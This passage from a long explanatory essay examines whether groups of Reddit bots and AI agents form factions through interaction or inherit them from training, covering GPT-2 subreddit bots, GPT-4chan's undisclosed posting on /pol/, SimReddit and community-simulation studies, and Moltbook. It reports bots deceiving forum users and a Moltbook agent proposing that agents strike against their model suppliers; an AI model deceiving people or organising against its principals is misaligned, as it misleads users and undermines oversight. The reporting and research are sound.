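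Retraining could have made the phrase last longer. An owner who fine-tuned a bot again on text that included the forum's own posts would have put the Commission into the model's weights. Whelan-Shamy and Carlon describe the bots as "trained on human and bot data", which may refer to such retraining, or only to the comments by bots in ordinary subreddits. Reddit's moderation program alone has written more than 600 million comments, according to *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026). ssi-bot's scripts could have collected the interactive forum's posts as easily as any other subreddit's, though its developers also showed owners how to leave out particular accounts. The developers warned that repetitive training text makes a bot repeat itself too much, so a bot trained on a running joke might well have kept repeating it.

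People could also have kept the joke alive. Anyone who liked the first post could have mentioned the Commission in a comment, and a bot answering that comment would have had the name in its prompt. Unlike the bots, people remembered a thread after it ended, and they had a chat channel where they could talk about the bots. An owner could also have logged in to a bot's account and typed the line by hand, which verifying the account would not have prevented.

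Bruns's notes on Whelan-Shamy and Carlon's conference talk make this human role easy to miss. He describes a space where bots interact without human involvement, and his figures for the number of bots and their posting schedule match The Daily Dot's and Know Your Meme's descriptions of r/SubredditSimulator in 2015. Whelan-Shamy and Carlon call the interactive forum "Subreddit Simulator", so either the talk or the notes probably confused the two forums. Someone who combined the notes with the story of the Commission would conclude that only bots could have spread the phrase. The confusion also makes it unclear which forum's bot creators said that the bots needed a rule-based system of interaction.

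Whelan-Shamy and Carlon's account of bots creating culture suggests something stronger, a lasting convention. That would mean several bots mentioning the Commission in new threads, without a prompt that contained it, and using it in much the same way each time, perhaps to approve a post. But ssi-bot's design doesn't seem to give models any memory of earlier threads, so either retraining or people would have had to carry a convention from one thread to the next. If people did, the convention was largely theirs.

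| Explanation | Where the phrase should turn up | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying from the prompt | Below an earlier use in the same thread, apart from new posts by u/Urist_Chensusaku | The comments above each use |
| Retraining on the forum's posts | In new threads, from bots whose owners retrained them after the first use | How likely the saved model is to write the name when its prompt doesn't contain it |
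| Human encouragement | Soon after a person mentions the Commission | Who wrote the comments above each use |
| Lasting convention | In new threads over several months, from several bots, with a steady meaning | Whether the uses continue when people stop mentioning it |

Much of this evidence should still exist. Sun and colleagues took their bots' posting histories from a public archive of Reddit and retrieved the posts that the bots were answering. Searching the same archive for "Imperial Haiku Commission" should turn up the date, account and preceding comment for most uses. Sun and colleagues also measured how many words each bot's replies shared with the posts above them, which would help identify the bots that copied habitually.

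The upload dates on Hugging Face would help with the question of retraining, because a model uploaded before the phrase first appeared can't have learned it from the forum. Anyone could load a later model and compare its probability of writing "Haiku" after "Imperial" with that of the original GPT-2.

Whelan-Shamy and Carlon call their 2023 text an extended abstract and leave the results of the ethnography to longer work. Carlon's doctoral thesis draws on three years of ethnography on Reddit and covers "automated play", according to ADM+S Centre's *Dr Dominique Carlon awarded 2026 AoIR Dissertation Award* (2026), so it may contain a fuller account of the Commission. On the 2023 evidence, the most likely explanation is that bots copied the phrase from one another within threads, probably with some help from people. That would still be a weak and short-lived kind of group behaviour formed by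 interaction, since the other bots would not have written the phrase without reading it. It would not be a faction, because nothing suggests that the bots that mentioned the Commission treated one another differently from the rest.

### Four communities in 2021, one growing in 2024

Sun and colleagues traced 3,389 Reddit bots from 2005 to 2025 and sorted them into 18 types. Conversational bots, one of these types, posted far more submissions at the end of 2020 and the beginning of 2021, which they attribute to GPT-2 bots on r/SubSimulatorGPT2, r/SubSimGPT2Interactive and some smaller projects.

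Researchers found that there were four communities of GPT-2 bots in 2021. Three were simulated subreddits: r/SubSimulatorGPT2, r/SubSimGPT2Interactive and r/CoopandPabloPlayHouse. The fourth, r/CoopandPabloArtHouse, was for showing what generative models could do. By 2024 the communities had largely dissolved, and only r/SubSimGPT2Interactive had grown.

Having many owners may have helped r/SubSimGPT2Interactive survive. r/SubSimulatorGPT2 depended on one person's script, whereas the interactive forum could continue after losing an owner. Hobbyists were still making bots after Reddit began charging for its programming interface on 1 July 2023, and the forum's group uploaded *pics_GPT2_bot* that December. People could also talk to the bots, which probably gave them more reason to return.

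"Community" has a thin meaning in these findings. Sun and colleagues linked two bots if they posted in the same subreddits during the same year. The strength of the link between bots i and j was

w = Σ min(nᵢ, nⱼ)

where nᵢ and nⱼ are the numbers of posts the two bots made in a subreddit, and the sum runs over all the subreddits they shared. If one bot posted 400 times on the interactive forum and another 150 times, the link would be 150, even if neither ever answered the other. Sun and colleagues interpret this number as the most encounters the pair could have had, and they did not examine the replies themselves. Four clusters on their chart therefore show that GPT-2 bots gathered in four places. The chart can't show whether any of the bots had allies there.

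The sample also favours well-liked bots. Sun and colleagues drew it from two projects that count "good bot" and "bad bot" replies to Reddit accounts, and kept only accounts with at least ten votes. They acknowledge that this undercounts malicious bots, which may disappear before they collect ten. A bot banned early, as u/Uncle-Joe-Bot may have been, could easily be missing. The threshold probably also favoured the interactive forum over the others because people there could reply to bots directly, which may explain some of its apparent growth.

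The Lemmy community calls itself the "new home" of r/SubSimGPT2Interactive and apologises in advance for anything offensive its bots might write. It has had 125 readers. Many posts imitate people introducing themselves before answering questions from Reddit users, and some stop after "Hi Reddit".

Two posts there include marks that the program should have removed. These marks, apparently unlike disumbrationist's, contain account names. In one of the leaked exchanges, "I'm in love with you too!" appears under the account name sausagenchein, followed by "I love you too!" If the owners of these later bots trained them on text that named each speaker, a model could have learned to answer one regular more warmly than another, but that preference would have stayed fixed until the owner retrained the model.

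## GPT-4chan, 2022: a model of one hostile community released among its members

Visitors to r/SubSimGPT2Interactive knew they were among bots, and either the moderators or Reddit had banned u/Uncle-Joe-Bot. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who explains machine-learning research on YouTube, applied much the same method to a far more hostile community, then let his bots post among its members without telling them. He revealed this in a video on 3 June, calling his model, GPT-4chan, "the most horrible model on the internet".

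### The board and the model

4chan is a message board where people post anonymously and old threads disappear. Kilcher chose its "Politically Incorrect" board, known as /pol/. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016), a study of more than 8 million posts from two and a half months on /pol/, found users all over the world and a great deal of hate speech. Users often treat Jews, immigrants and black people, among others, as enemies, and they also suspect one another. *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) describes them as constantly expecting federal agents to intrude.

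Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, on an existing archive of /pol/ posts. Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) had released the archive with *Raiders of the Lost Kek* so that researchers could study material 4chan had deleted. It contained 134.5 million posts from 3.3 million threads between June 2016 and November 2019, roughly 270 times as many posts as disumbrationist had usually taken from a subreddit. GPT-J had about 17 times as many parameters as the GPT-2 model behind the first bots on r/SubSimulatorGPT2.

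Kilcher trained the model for a single pass over the data, according to PromptLayer's catalogue entry, *gpt-4chan*. That was evidently enough for it to memorise text that users often paste. In a comment on Kilcher's Reddit announcement, *This is the worst AI ever*, one visitor to his demonstration website reported typing "My name is John" and getting the rest of a well-known pasted text.

Samples from the same discussion include post numbers, which 4chan users cite to show which post they are answering. The model had evidently learned to write threads as well as single posts. According to Kilcher, it could also discuss events from long after November 2019. Each bot's prompt probably included the thread it was joining, which would help explain this, since people in the thread would already have mentioned the news.

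### Thirty thousand posts and a poster from the Seychelles

Kilcher ran ten bots according to Mellor's *This breaches every principle of human research ethics* (2022), or nine according to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022). They posted about 15,000 times in 24 hours, which Kilcher put at more than 10% of all posts on /pol/ that day. If there were ten bots, each posted about once a minute. He then adjusted them and ran them for another day, bringing the total to over 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads, according to The Next Web.

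Many users took about two days to realise that something was wrong, and many of them noticed only one of the bots, according to Engadget's *AI trained on 4chan's most hateful board is just as toxic*. /pol/ displays a country for each poster, and this one appeared to be in the Seychelles. Users named it "seychelles anon" and started threads to work out who it was. Some said it was a bot, others replied that it didn't respond like one, and some suspected a government agent. One user argued that a single person couldn't post so much: "this is many, a team, and they are here for a reason".

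That user was right that one poster couldn't be a single person, but then inferred a faction. The bots shared a model and an operator, but nothing in the accounts of the experiment suggests that they backed one another up or had any plan. Kilcher had decided that they should all post at once. The suspicion that government agents were involved probably came more from the board's habits than from anything the bots wrote.

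Users noticed the bots' blank posts and concluded that a program was responsible, though according to The Gradient (2022), an AI magazine, nobody on the board brought up language models. People on /pol/ often post a picture without any words, and such a post looks blank in a text-only archive. The model therefore learned to write blank posts, but the bots couldn't attach pictures.

Kilcher said that users were still accusing one another of being bots after he switched his off, and that "Seychelles" had become general slang on the board. He is the only source for this and gave no figures. If he was right, the word became a group marker through interaction among people rather than bots.

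A reader of the Reddit announcement asked whether the other nine bots had joined in the speculation about the Seychelles poster, but got no answer there. They may well have, since a bot given a thread full of accusations would be likely to add another, and it could have accused its own model of being a federal agent. Kilcher logged the bots' exchanges and offered them to researchers who contacted him, so they could check. If the bots chose posts to answer at random, only about one reply in ten would have gone to another bot, and the logs would mostly show bots replying to people.

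### Harm, consent and the echo chamber

Kilcher's critics objected to both the posting and his release of the model. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher in Adelaide, accused him of "human experiments without informing users, without consent or oversight". She added that many of 4chan's users were teenagers and that sites like it were known to radicalise people. She did not object to building a model from 4chan posts and testing it. In the discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, she was mainly concerned that anybody could download it, and she proposed that researchers be required to register and describe their plans, as they are for some medical data.

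Kilcher replied that he was a YouTuber, not an academic, and that this was "a prank and light-hearted trolling". He said he had limited the amount of posting, had not released the code for the bots, and had produced nothing that /pol/ users didn't see there every day. In The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan’s pile o’ bile* (2022), he said people on the board "were not impacted" beyond wondering about the person from the Seychelles. He repeatedly asked Oakden-Rayner for one concrete instance of harm, specifically one that someone couldn't have caused with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words.

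Nobody produced an example of harm when Kilcher asked for one, but this supports him less than it seems to, because the people exposed were anonymous and nobody followed them up. If a post had pushed a reader further towards violence, neither Kilcher nor his critics would have had any way of knowing. Os Keyes, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, told Vice that the demand missed the point because the harm was foreseeable. Keyes compared it to throwing petrol-station gift cards over a prison wall and refusing to call this foolish until a released prisoner starts a fire.

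The opposite claim was just as untested. Roman Ring, an engineer at DeepMind, said that the bots "self-evidently" fed 4chan's echo chamber and that it was "not impossible" that they had pushed somebody over the edge. The bots certainly added posts that echoed users' opinions. A researcher with Kilcher's logs could test whether this changed anyone's opinions by comparing what people wrote in the 7,000 threads with what they wrote in similar threads that no bot had joined. Kilcher did describe members accusing each other of being machines, a modest effect on the community.

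The charge about consent doesn't depend on any of this. Kilcher denied that the rules of research applied to him, but not that he had deceived the board's users. As Vee points out, the rules didn't formally apply, because no institution was overseeing his work. But Andrey Kurenkov, co-founder of The Gradient, reported there, based on messages from Kilcher's Discord server, that Kilcher had first intended to write a paper on whether people could tell the bots from humans. He dropped that plan, but the experiment on the board's users was much the same without the paper. Kurenkov judged the project harmful and unethical "to some extent", even if the effect was small.

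Kilcher defended the release by arguing that writing the bots was the hard part and that he had kept their code private. Kurenkov answered that Kilcher had still released the trained model and the means to run it, which saved others the earlier steps. People downloaded the model more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face disabled access. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company would probably have tried to talk Kilcher out of the posting. Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release, when it did not yet have a way to restrict access to a model.

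On 21 June, the Stanford professors Liang and Reich (2022) circulated a statement condemning the deployment. They wrote that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as learning to detect it, but not to post its output deceptively. By 5 July the statement had 360 signatures, including those of Papasavva and Zannettou, whose archive Kilcher had used. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* described a mass letter against one independent researcher as seeming like "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". Kilcher told The Verge that, if he had to criticise anything, it would be his decision to start the project, because he could have spent the time on something with a better outcome for the community.

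### A more truthful model?

Kilcher also claimed that fine-tuning on 4chan "measurably leads to a more truthful model". His evidence was that GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-J and OpenAI's GPT-3 on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to test whether models repeat popular misconceptions.

Kurenkov's explanation is that all these models did worse than chance. On a question with one true answer and three common myths, a random guess is right 25% of the time, but a model that has learned the myths from the web might be right only 20% of the time. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of posts can make the model lose some of what it learned earlier, so its choices become more random and its score rises towards 25%, even though it has learned no new facts. Kurenkov suggested that training GPT-J on random strings would raise the score further.

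GPT-4chan also did better when it had to write its own answers. But the test counts an answer as truthful if it avoids stating a falsehood, so a true but irrelevant remark passes. A model trained on a board where people often ignore the question could benefit from that. Another language model judged the answers, and it had probably seen little text like the posts on /pol/, which makes the result more doubtful.

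The score can therefore show that GPT-4chan repeated fewer of the myths in this test. It can't show that the model was more honest or better informed, and it doesn't measure how often the model repeated the board's own myths unless the questions include them. Vee credits Kilcher with exposing a weak test, and Kilcher told Vice that the results had revealed weaknesses in current benchmarks. That is a better argument than the claim that the model was more truthful.

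### Hostility with nobody to be hostile to

The most useful evidence on the question of factions comes from the website where Kilcher let people try the model. Each visitor used it alone, through a text box. One typed "hi" and got a rant about illegal immigrants and black Americans, with slurs. Another typed "hello", and the model's reply introduced its author as a proud white nationalist. Kathryn Cramer, the graduate student who started the discussion *Decision to Post* on the model's page, prompted the model with four harmless tweets. One produced a post consisting only of a racial slur, and another, about climate change, produced a conspiracy theory about Jews.

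The model's response to a third visitor's "hi" was more elaborate. The supposed author said he wouldn't be posting for a while because he was going to an anti-immigration protest in a mask, and that he had some disagreements with the movement's leaders. The same model also wrote sympathetic replies to him, including advice about using a mask to protect his identity. If an observer had found this exchange under several account names on a network of AI agents, it would have looked like strong evidence of a faction.

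These trials are anecdotes, and people are more likely to report a shocking answer than a dull one. One visitor typed "The meaning of life" and received an uplifting paragraph about happiness, which another reader put down to GPT-J's original training. Cramer estimated from her four attempts that perhaps 20,000 of the 30,000 posts on /pol/ were toxic, but that is too small a sample to support the figure, and Kilcher maintained that his bots were among the mildest posters on the board. The visitors also didn't run the same prompts through plain GPT-J for comparison. Still, "hi" gives a model no reason to mention immigrants, so the most likely source is the fine-tuning text, in which so many threads turned to immigrants whatever their subject.

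A later experiment suggests that a model can still learn some things from such text after the hostility is removed. For *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), researchers had a language model rewrite exchanges from /pol/ without the abuse, then fine-tuned a small Google model on the result. The fine-tuned model scored 92% on a quiz about facts mentioned in the original messages, which was better than before the training. Its answers also sounded more human. A larger model, asked to spot machine-written replies, missed 31% of them, up from about 4% before the training. This test did not measure whether the answers still sounded like /pol/.

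Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie of the Middlebury terrorism centre had tested the same process more systematically on extremist writing in 2019, before anyone released such a model among the people it imitated. They used a separate copy of GPT-2 for each of four ideologies. OpenAI's announcement of the largest GPT-2 that November listed these as white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The researchers gave the models prompts and compared each one's output with its source material and with the output of the other three. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, they found that the models could produce "substantively consistent text".

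The four models in that experiment did not belong to a community or even post to one another. Each model's consistency came from its own collection of text, and would have been there if the researchers had run only that model. Each was also consistent in only one ideology. The centre's follow-up, *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020), calls the GPT-2 models brittle, because a white supremacist one could not easily be made to write Islamist propaganda. Several such models on one forum would therefore look like fixed and irreconcilable camps, although each would be just as dogmatic alone.

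The 2019 study did not establish whether readers would take the text for genuine extremist writing, and the centre still planned a survey of experts and laypeople to find out. The centre did test a detection program, GROVER, which missed most of the output but almost never mistook human writing for a machine's. Such a program can still be useful against an account that posts constantly. If it catches 3% of a bot's posts, a bot that posts 200 times will trigger it about six times, while a person who posts as often should rarely trigger it. On an anonymous board, an investigator would first have to work out which posts came from the same source.

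By 2020 an operator no longer needed a separate model for each camp. The follow-up found that GPT-3 had already learned the quirks of extremist communities from its general training, from the QAnon conspiracy movement to the neo-Nazi Atomwaffen Division, and that a few examples in a prompt were enough to bring them out. An observer could look for the source of a GPT-2 bot's hostility in the training text somebody had chosen for it. A GPT-3 bot's hostility could come from a few lines of instructions, and changing those lines could make the same model take the opposite side.

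## SimReddit, 2022: communities generated from a description, without fine-tuning

Kilcher needed an archive of /pol/ posts to imitate the board. In August 2022, two months after his video, *Social Simulacra* (Park, Popowski and colleagues, 2022) described a way to fill a forum with members and arguments before anyone had posted there. The researchers put everything specific to the community into their prompts to GPT-3 and did no fine-tuning.

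SimReddit was a tool for people who design online communities. A designer can test a new forum with a few volunteers, but many problems appear only when many people use it, and by then the rules are harder to change. SimReddit showed the designer an imitation of the busy forum beforehand.

### From a description to a populated forum

The designer supplies the community's goal, its rules and descriptions of a few sample members. A forum for people who keep bees in cities, for example, might have the goal of swapping advice and the rules "no selling" and "be patient with beginners". Its sample members might be a retired teacher with two hives on her roof and a student whose first colony died last winter.

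GPT-3 then invents more members like the few already described, perhaps a chef whose neighbours have complained about stings. Park and colleagues' prompts can produce thousands of distinct members this way.

GPT-3 then writes the threads. For an opening post, it receives descriptions of the forum and of the simulated member, and for a reply, it also receives the post being answered. SimReddit changes the speaker by changing a line of text, so the teacher and the chef share the same weights. Before January 2020, disumbrationist's script changed the speaker by choosing among separately trained models, but after that the accounts on r/SubSimulatorGPT2 shared weights too.

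Each SubSimulatorGPT2 bot imitated a whole subreddit. SimReddit members have individual characters, which makes them look more like a group of people. But a one-line description of a chef and his neighbours doesn't include his past interactions, such as who was rude to him last week.

GPT-3 also generates the trolls. Park and colleagues point out that the training data of large language models includes a wide variety of good and bad behaviour on social media. A prompt can therefore produce a spammer or a bully without the designer first collecting abusive posts. This helps the designer test rules, such as a ban on selling, that are hard to judge until someone tries to break them.

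The designer can then rewrite the goal, the rules or the members and generate the forum again. Park and colleagues report that the simulated behaviour changed appropriately when the design did. The WhatIf function simulates how a thread might go if someone stepped in, for example if a moderator answered the bully. Another function, Multiverse, generates alternative versions from the same description. If the beekeepers split over pesticides in one version, the designer can check whether they do in the others.

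### What the description leaves to the model

The designer of the beekeeping forum wrote nothing about how beekeepers talk, so GPT-3 supplies their jargon, usual complaints and subjects of disagreement from whatever it learned in pre-training. The group identity is still inherited, but most of it no longer comes from text that somebody chose. An observer can read the designer's description, but the rest of the identity is spread through a model trained on a large part of the web.

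A model can also simulate a forum for a group that has never had one, but it can then draw only on other people's writing about the group. If the web contains more jokes about vegans than posts by vegans, a simulated vegan forum may reflect what outsiders think vegans are like. The owner of the chess bot on r/SubSimGPT2Interactive had to add a high-IQ society to the training text by hand to get that kind of stereotype.

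A one-sentence prompt can be enough to imitate a well-known group. *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty* (2025) describes prompting models with "You are a Russian military blogger analyzing events from a pro-Russian perspective", and a similar sentence for the Ukrainian side. Experts who reviewed the answers found them appropriate to each community. The researchers also compared how the answers presented two events of the 2022 invasion, at Bucha and Mariupol, with how human annotators had classified the presentation of the same events. The two distributions differed by less than 0.15 on a scale where 0 means they are identical.

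That is a good match, but an easy case, because the sentence states which side the blogger is on, people had argued over both events at great length, and the researchers tried several wordings before settling on this one. Other researchers put some of the community's text back into the prompt. One method in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment* gives the model 250 tweets by a community's members on a topic, then asks it to "speak like a member from this community".

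### Telling a generated conversation from a real one

To test SimReddit, Park and colleagues used 50 subreddits created after GPT-3's release. The model's training data could not have included them, so it could not succeed by repeating what their members had written. The data might still have included similar subreddits, but the method is meant to use what the model learned from such communities.

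The judges saw a real conversation from a subreddit beside a generated one and had to say which was real. They were wrong 41% of the time. A judge who guessed every time would be wrong 50% of the time. If we suppose that judges either spot the generated conversation or guess, and call the share they spot k, then

error rate = (1 − k) / 2

An error rate of 41% gives a k of 0.18, so the judges did as well as people who recognise about one generated conversation in five and guess at random on the rest.

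Newer models have done about as well in a similar test. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people compared human and generated discussions side by side and mistook the generated ones for human 39% of the time. They picked out the generated discussion only 56% of the time when it was written by Llama 3, a model from Meta, which by the same formula means they recognised about one in eight.

These tests measure whether a conversation looks human, not whether it resembles a particular community. For example, judges may accept a polite exchange about swarms from the simulated forum because people do write like that, even if the real forum's regulars are notorious for despising beginners. The members who read disumbrationist's culture war thread were better placed to judge a likeness because they knew the habits being imitated.

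Park and colleagues also gave the tool to 16 designers, who used it to improve their designs. For this purpose, it may not matter much how closely the simulation resembles a real community. If a simulated troll exposes a loophole in the rules, the designer can close it even if no such troll would ever have appeared. The resemblance matters much more when someone uses a simulation to find out what an existing group would say.

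### GPT-4 among Trump's and Clinton's supporters

In *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (June 2025), Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo had GPT-4 stand in for particular members of r/The_Donald and r/HillaryClinton in threads from the 2016 presidential race between Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. They removed one comment from a thread, gave GPT-4 everything above it and asked it to reply as the comment's author would.

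They chose users who had commented in both 2015 and 2016, which left out everybody who joined during the election year. This gave them 5,488 comments by 387 users of r/The_Donald and 5,220 by 100 users of r/HillaryClinton. For each comment they tried four versions of the prompt:

- no information about the user
- the user's own comments from 2015, with what each one was answering
- one invented comment that strongly supported the subreddit's candidate
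- one invented comment that strongly attacked the candidate

GPT-4 also classified every comment as for, against or neutral towards the candidate.

With no information about the user, the model wrote mostly neutral comments. Only 1.8% of those for r/The_Donald and 0.6% of those for r/HillaryClinton opposed the subreddit's candidate. With the users' real histories, more comments supported the candidate and almost none opposed the candidate, although 22.3% of the histories from r/The_Donald and 11.0% of those from r/HillaryClinton did.

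The real histories are an imperfect standard, since the real comments GPT-4 was replacing were mostly neutral too. The invented histories give a cleaner comparison. More than half of GPT-4's comments backed the candidate when it was given a supporter's history, but fewer than 30% attacked the candidate in either subreddit when it was given an opponent's.

The invented histories contain an anachronism that Cirulli and colleagues don't discuss. The Trump supporter writes that "we need Trump back", and the opponent warns against electing him again. Both comments make sense only after Trump's first term, but the model had to use them in threads from 2016, before he had held any office. This may have made the comments odder than necessary, but it can't explain the missing opposition, because the comment attacking Clinton contains no anachronism and had the same weak effect.

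Cirulli and colleagues suggest two explanations. OpenAI designed GPT-4 as a helpful assistant, which may discourage it from contradicting people, and disagreeing requires an argument, while agreeing can be brief. The prompt may also have contributed, because the opponent had a single comment to establish his views and the thread below it was written largely by people who disagreed with him. Longer prompts produced slightly more comments in favour of the candidate, especially in r/HillaryClinton.

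Whatever the cause, GPT-4 made both communities look more united than they were, which is another way for unconnected bots to look like allies.

GPT-4 hardly ever wrote anything violent either. It classified about 1% or less of its own output as violent in every version. Kilcher's fine-tuning had taught GPT-J both the vocabulary and the abuse of /pol/. When a model is only prompted, its developer's efforts to make it polite still apply, even when it imitates people who aren't.

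Cirulli and colleagues found it hard to tell the real and generated comments apart by reading them. In r/The_Donald, the real users' sentences averaged 18.0 words or word-pieces, and those that GPT-4 wrote from their histories averaged 17.7. But a simple classifier they trained could easily tell the real users from the four kinds of simulated ones. They converted each comment into 1,536 numbers representing its meaning and gave the classifier each user's averages. It recognised 99% of the real users from r/The_Donald and 98.5% of those from r/HillaryClinton.

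That is far better than the 43.6% Diwan and colleagues achieved for the SubSimulatorGPT2 bots, but the task was easier. There were five classes instead of 108, and averaging a user's comments reduces the influence of generic ones.

When Cirulli and colleagues plotted users from both subreddits on one chart, the real Trump and Clinton supporters overlapped, while the simulated users formed separate clusters. On this measure, the two groups of real supporters resembled each other more than they resembled their simulated counterparts. The chart uses t-SNE, which distorts distances, but the classifier's results and the original distances also show a gap between real and simulated users. Making GPT-4's word choice more random didn't close the gap.

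The users' histories seem to have added little. Simulated users were generally most likely to resemble their originals when GPT-4 had the real history or no history. Much of the resemblance must therefore have come from the thread, which was in the prompt in both cases.

### 207 subreddits and the same pandemic

In *Handle with CARE*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) tested many more communities. They collected news articles about Covid-19 that people had posted to 207 subreddits in 2020, and took up to five of the most upvoted direct comments on each post as the community's reaction. The final set has 9,947 comments on 2,194 posts.

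Two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, then wrote one comment for each post under three conditions. The first prompt contained only the headline and the opening of the article. The second also named the subreddit. The third added the subreddit's description of itself and an instruction to reason step by step about the community's values before writing.

OpenAI's GPT-5 labelled the tone of every comment, real or simulated, with one adjective, such as "sarcastic" or "weary". Three people checked a sample of 207 comments and accepted about 96% of the labels. Wen and colleagues sorted the 362 adjectives into 141 groups of near-synonyms and classed each comment's attitude as positive, negative or neutral based on its tone.

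Wen and colleagues ranked the 207 communities by how positive their real comments were, then by how positive their simulated comments were. The two rankings agreed much better when the prompt named the subreddit, especially for the newer model.

Knowing the subreddit's name helped far less with predicting the reaction to a particular article. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the community's attitude 63% of the time without the name and 62% with it, while the newer model went from 59% to 63%. Picking a tone at random matched 40% of the time, and even using the most upvoted real comment matched only 68%, so a model that had only the headline was already close to the practical limit. Most communities probably felt much the same about news of rising deaths, so knowing which community was reacting added little.

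The simulated comments have more room for improvement in tone. The table gives the share whose tone was in the same group as that of at least one real comment on the same post, and the share that GPT-5 labelled sarcastic. Of the real comments, 22% were sarcastic.

| What the prompt contained | Tone matched, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tone matched, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Sarcastic, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sarcastic, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
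|---|---|---|---|---|
| The news only | 41% | 36% | 37% | 35% |
| The news and the subreddit's name | 40% | 42% | 30% | 28% |
| Also its self-description, with step-by-step reasoning | 37% | 38% | 22% | 23% |

With the last prompt, the models produced almost exactly as much sarcasm as the real comments contained, but the tones matched less often than with the name alone. Wen and colleagues suspect that the models had learned how much sarcasm to produce but not which news would provoke it. For example, if a community is sarcastic about 22% of articles and a model is sarcastic about a random 22%, the totals agree, but both are sarcastic about the same article only 0.22 × 0.22, or about 5%, of the time.

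An earlier version of the study, *Modeling Community Attitude through Reaction Tone* (Wen and Ma, 2026), concluded that naming the community in a prompt did not inherently make a simulation more faithful. The longer version found, more precisely, that the models could approximate a subreddit's average mood but not its response to an event.

The threads dated from 2020, so both Gemini models may also have had the advantage of reading some of them in training, which would make their misses more telling. Park and colleagues had been careful to deny GPT-3 that advantage.

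Wen and colleagues also report that conditioning helped some communities and hurt others. With the name added, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the tone better in 79 subreddits and worse in 85. From the first prompt to the third, the newer model improved in 88 and got worse in 88. They take this as a sign of unequal treatment, but chance could produce much of the variation. Each subreddit had only about eleven posts, so one comment moved its score by roughly nine percentage points, and even if the prompt made no difference, about as many scores would rise as fall.

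Chance is a poorer explanation for the older model's decline between the first prompt and the third, when 71 subreddits improved and 103 got worse. A split that uneven would be unusual if improvement and decline were equally likely. The extra description and reasoning probably made that model's imitations slightly worse.

The reactions simulated by both models were also too negative. When a community's real reaction was negative, the simulated attitudes were about right on average, but when it was neutral or positive, the models still tended to write something negative.

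An older Gemini model, 1.0 Pro, showed a similar tendency on r/science, a calmer subreddit. In *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) had it write comments in the style of particular users, based on their earlier comments there. Its comments matched the real ones in sentence type (question or statement) about 91% of the time, but in whether they were angry only 54% of the time. They were generally angrier and less joyful than those of the people it was imitating.

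Part of that anger may come from the measurement. The program that Jain and colleagues used divides each comment's score among six emotions, none of them neutral, so it scores even a dry correction about sample size as emotional. Still, the results differ strikingly from those for GPT-4, which made supporters of Trump and Clinton more agreeable than the real ones were. The studies used different subreddits and different measures, so they can't show how much of the difference is due to the models. Running both models on the same subreddit with the same prompt would show this. If Gemini's version of r/science turned out more quarrelsome than GPT-4's, some of the community's apparent anger would have come from the way Google trained Gemini.

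## How to tell an inherited faction from one that agents form

A model's training can make a simulated community angrier or friendlier than the real one, so a group's posts are a poor guide to how its members came to agree. The problem became more pressing in early 2026, when agents on Moltbook seemed to be founding religions and planning a strike. The agents might have formed these groups by interacting with one another, or each might have got its role from its training and its owner.

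### Moltbook and three of its groups

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. It works much like Reddit, with threads, votes and topical boards called submolts, but its members are AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions. They run on OpenClaw, free software for building a personal assistant. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains how these agents come to post. An agent's owner can edit files that describe its character, and OpenClaw adds these to the prompt every time it calls the model. At regular intervals OpenClaw activates the agent, which may then read the feed, post, comment and vote. The agent may also handle its owner's documents and errands, so it can join Moltbook with a lot of stored information about its owner.

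Ning Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that the news site 404 Media found an exposed database through which people could post as any agent, although Moltbook's documentation said that people could only watch. The security company Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed. Most agents never posted, and Luo and colleagues found only 20,894 with at least one post by 2 February. Meta bought the platform in March, according to a Reuters report listed in *Form Without Function* (2026).

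Scott Alexander, who now writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, visited in the first days. In Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, he says he asked his own copy of Claude to take part, and its comments were much like everyone else's. This convinced him that models could write such posts, though people might still have prompted the most interesting ones. A few days later, Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* described the site's groups, including these three:

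- Crustafarianism, or the Church of Molt, is a lobster-themed religion with 64 "prophets", five tenets and, according to Fortune (2026), a scripture called "The Book of Molt".
- Emergence is a vaguer faith about AIs awakening to consciousness. An agent called TokhyAgent spread it by leaving hundreds of invitations under other agents' posts.
- ClaudeAlliance, a would-be labour organiser, proposed that agents strike against the companies supplying their models by switching to open-source models for 24 hours on 1 March. Two others, DialecticalBot and DialecticClawd, offered to join.

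### Five tests

The five tests below are an original proposal, not an established method, though researchers have published versions of some of them.

| Test | What an investigator does | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Runs each agent alone, before it has read any other agent's posts | Whether the agent already had the marker |
| Swap | Changes the message an agent is answering, or only the name and group shown beside it | Whether the agent responds to the words or to the author's group |
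| Memory | Erases what one agent has stored, then what all of them have stored | Whether the group depends on its own history |
| Cost | Looks for members who give something up for the group or treat outsiders worse | Whether the members are a faction or only talk alike |
| Source | Searches the training text and the owners' instructions for the marker | Where an inherited marker came from |

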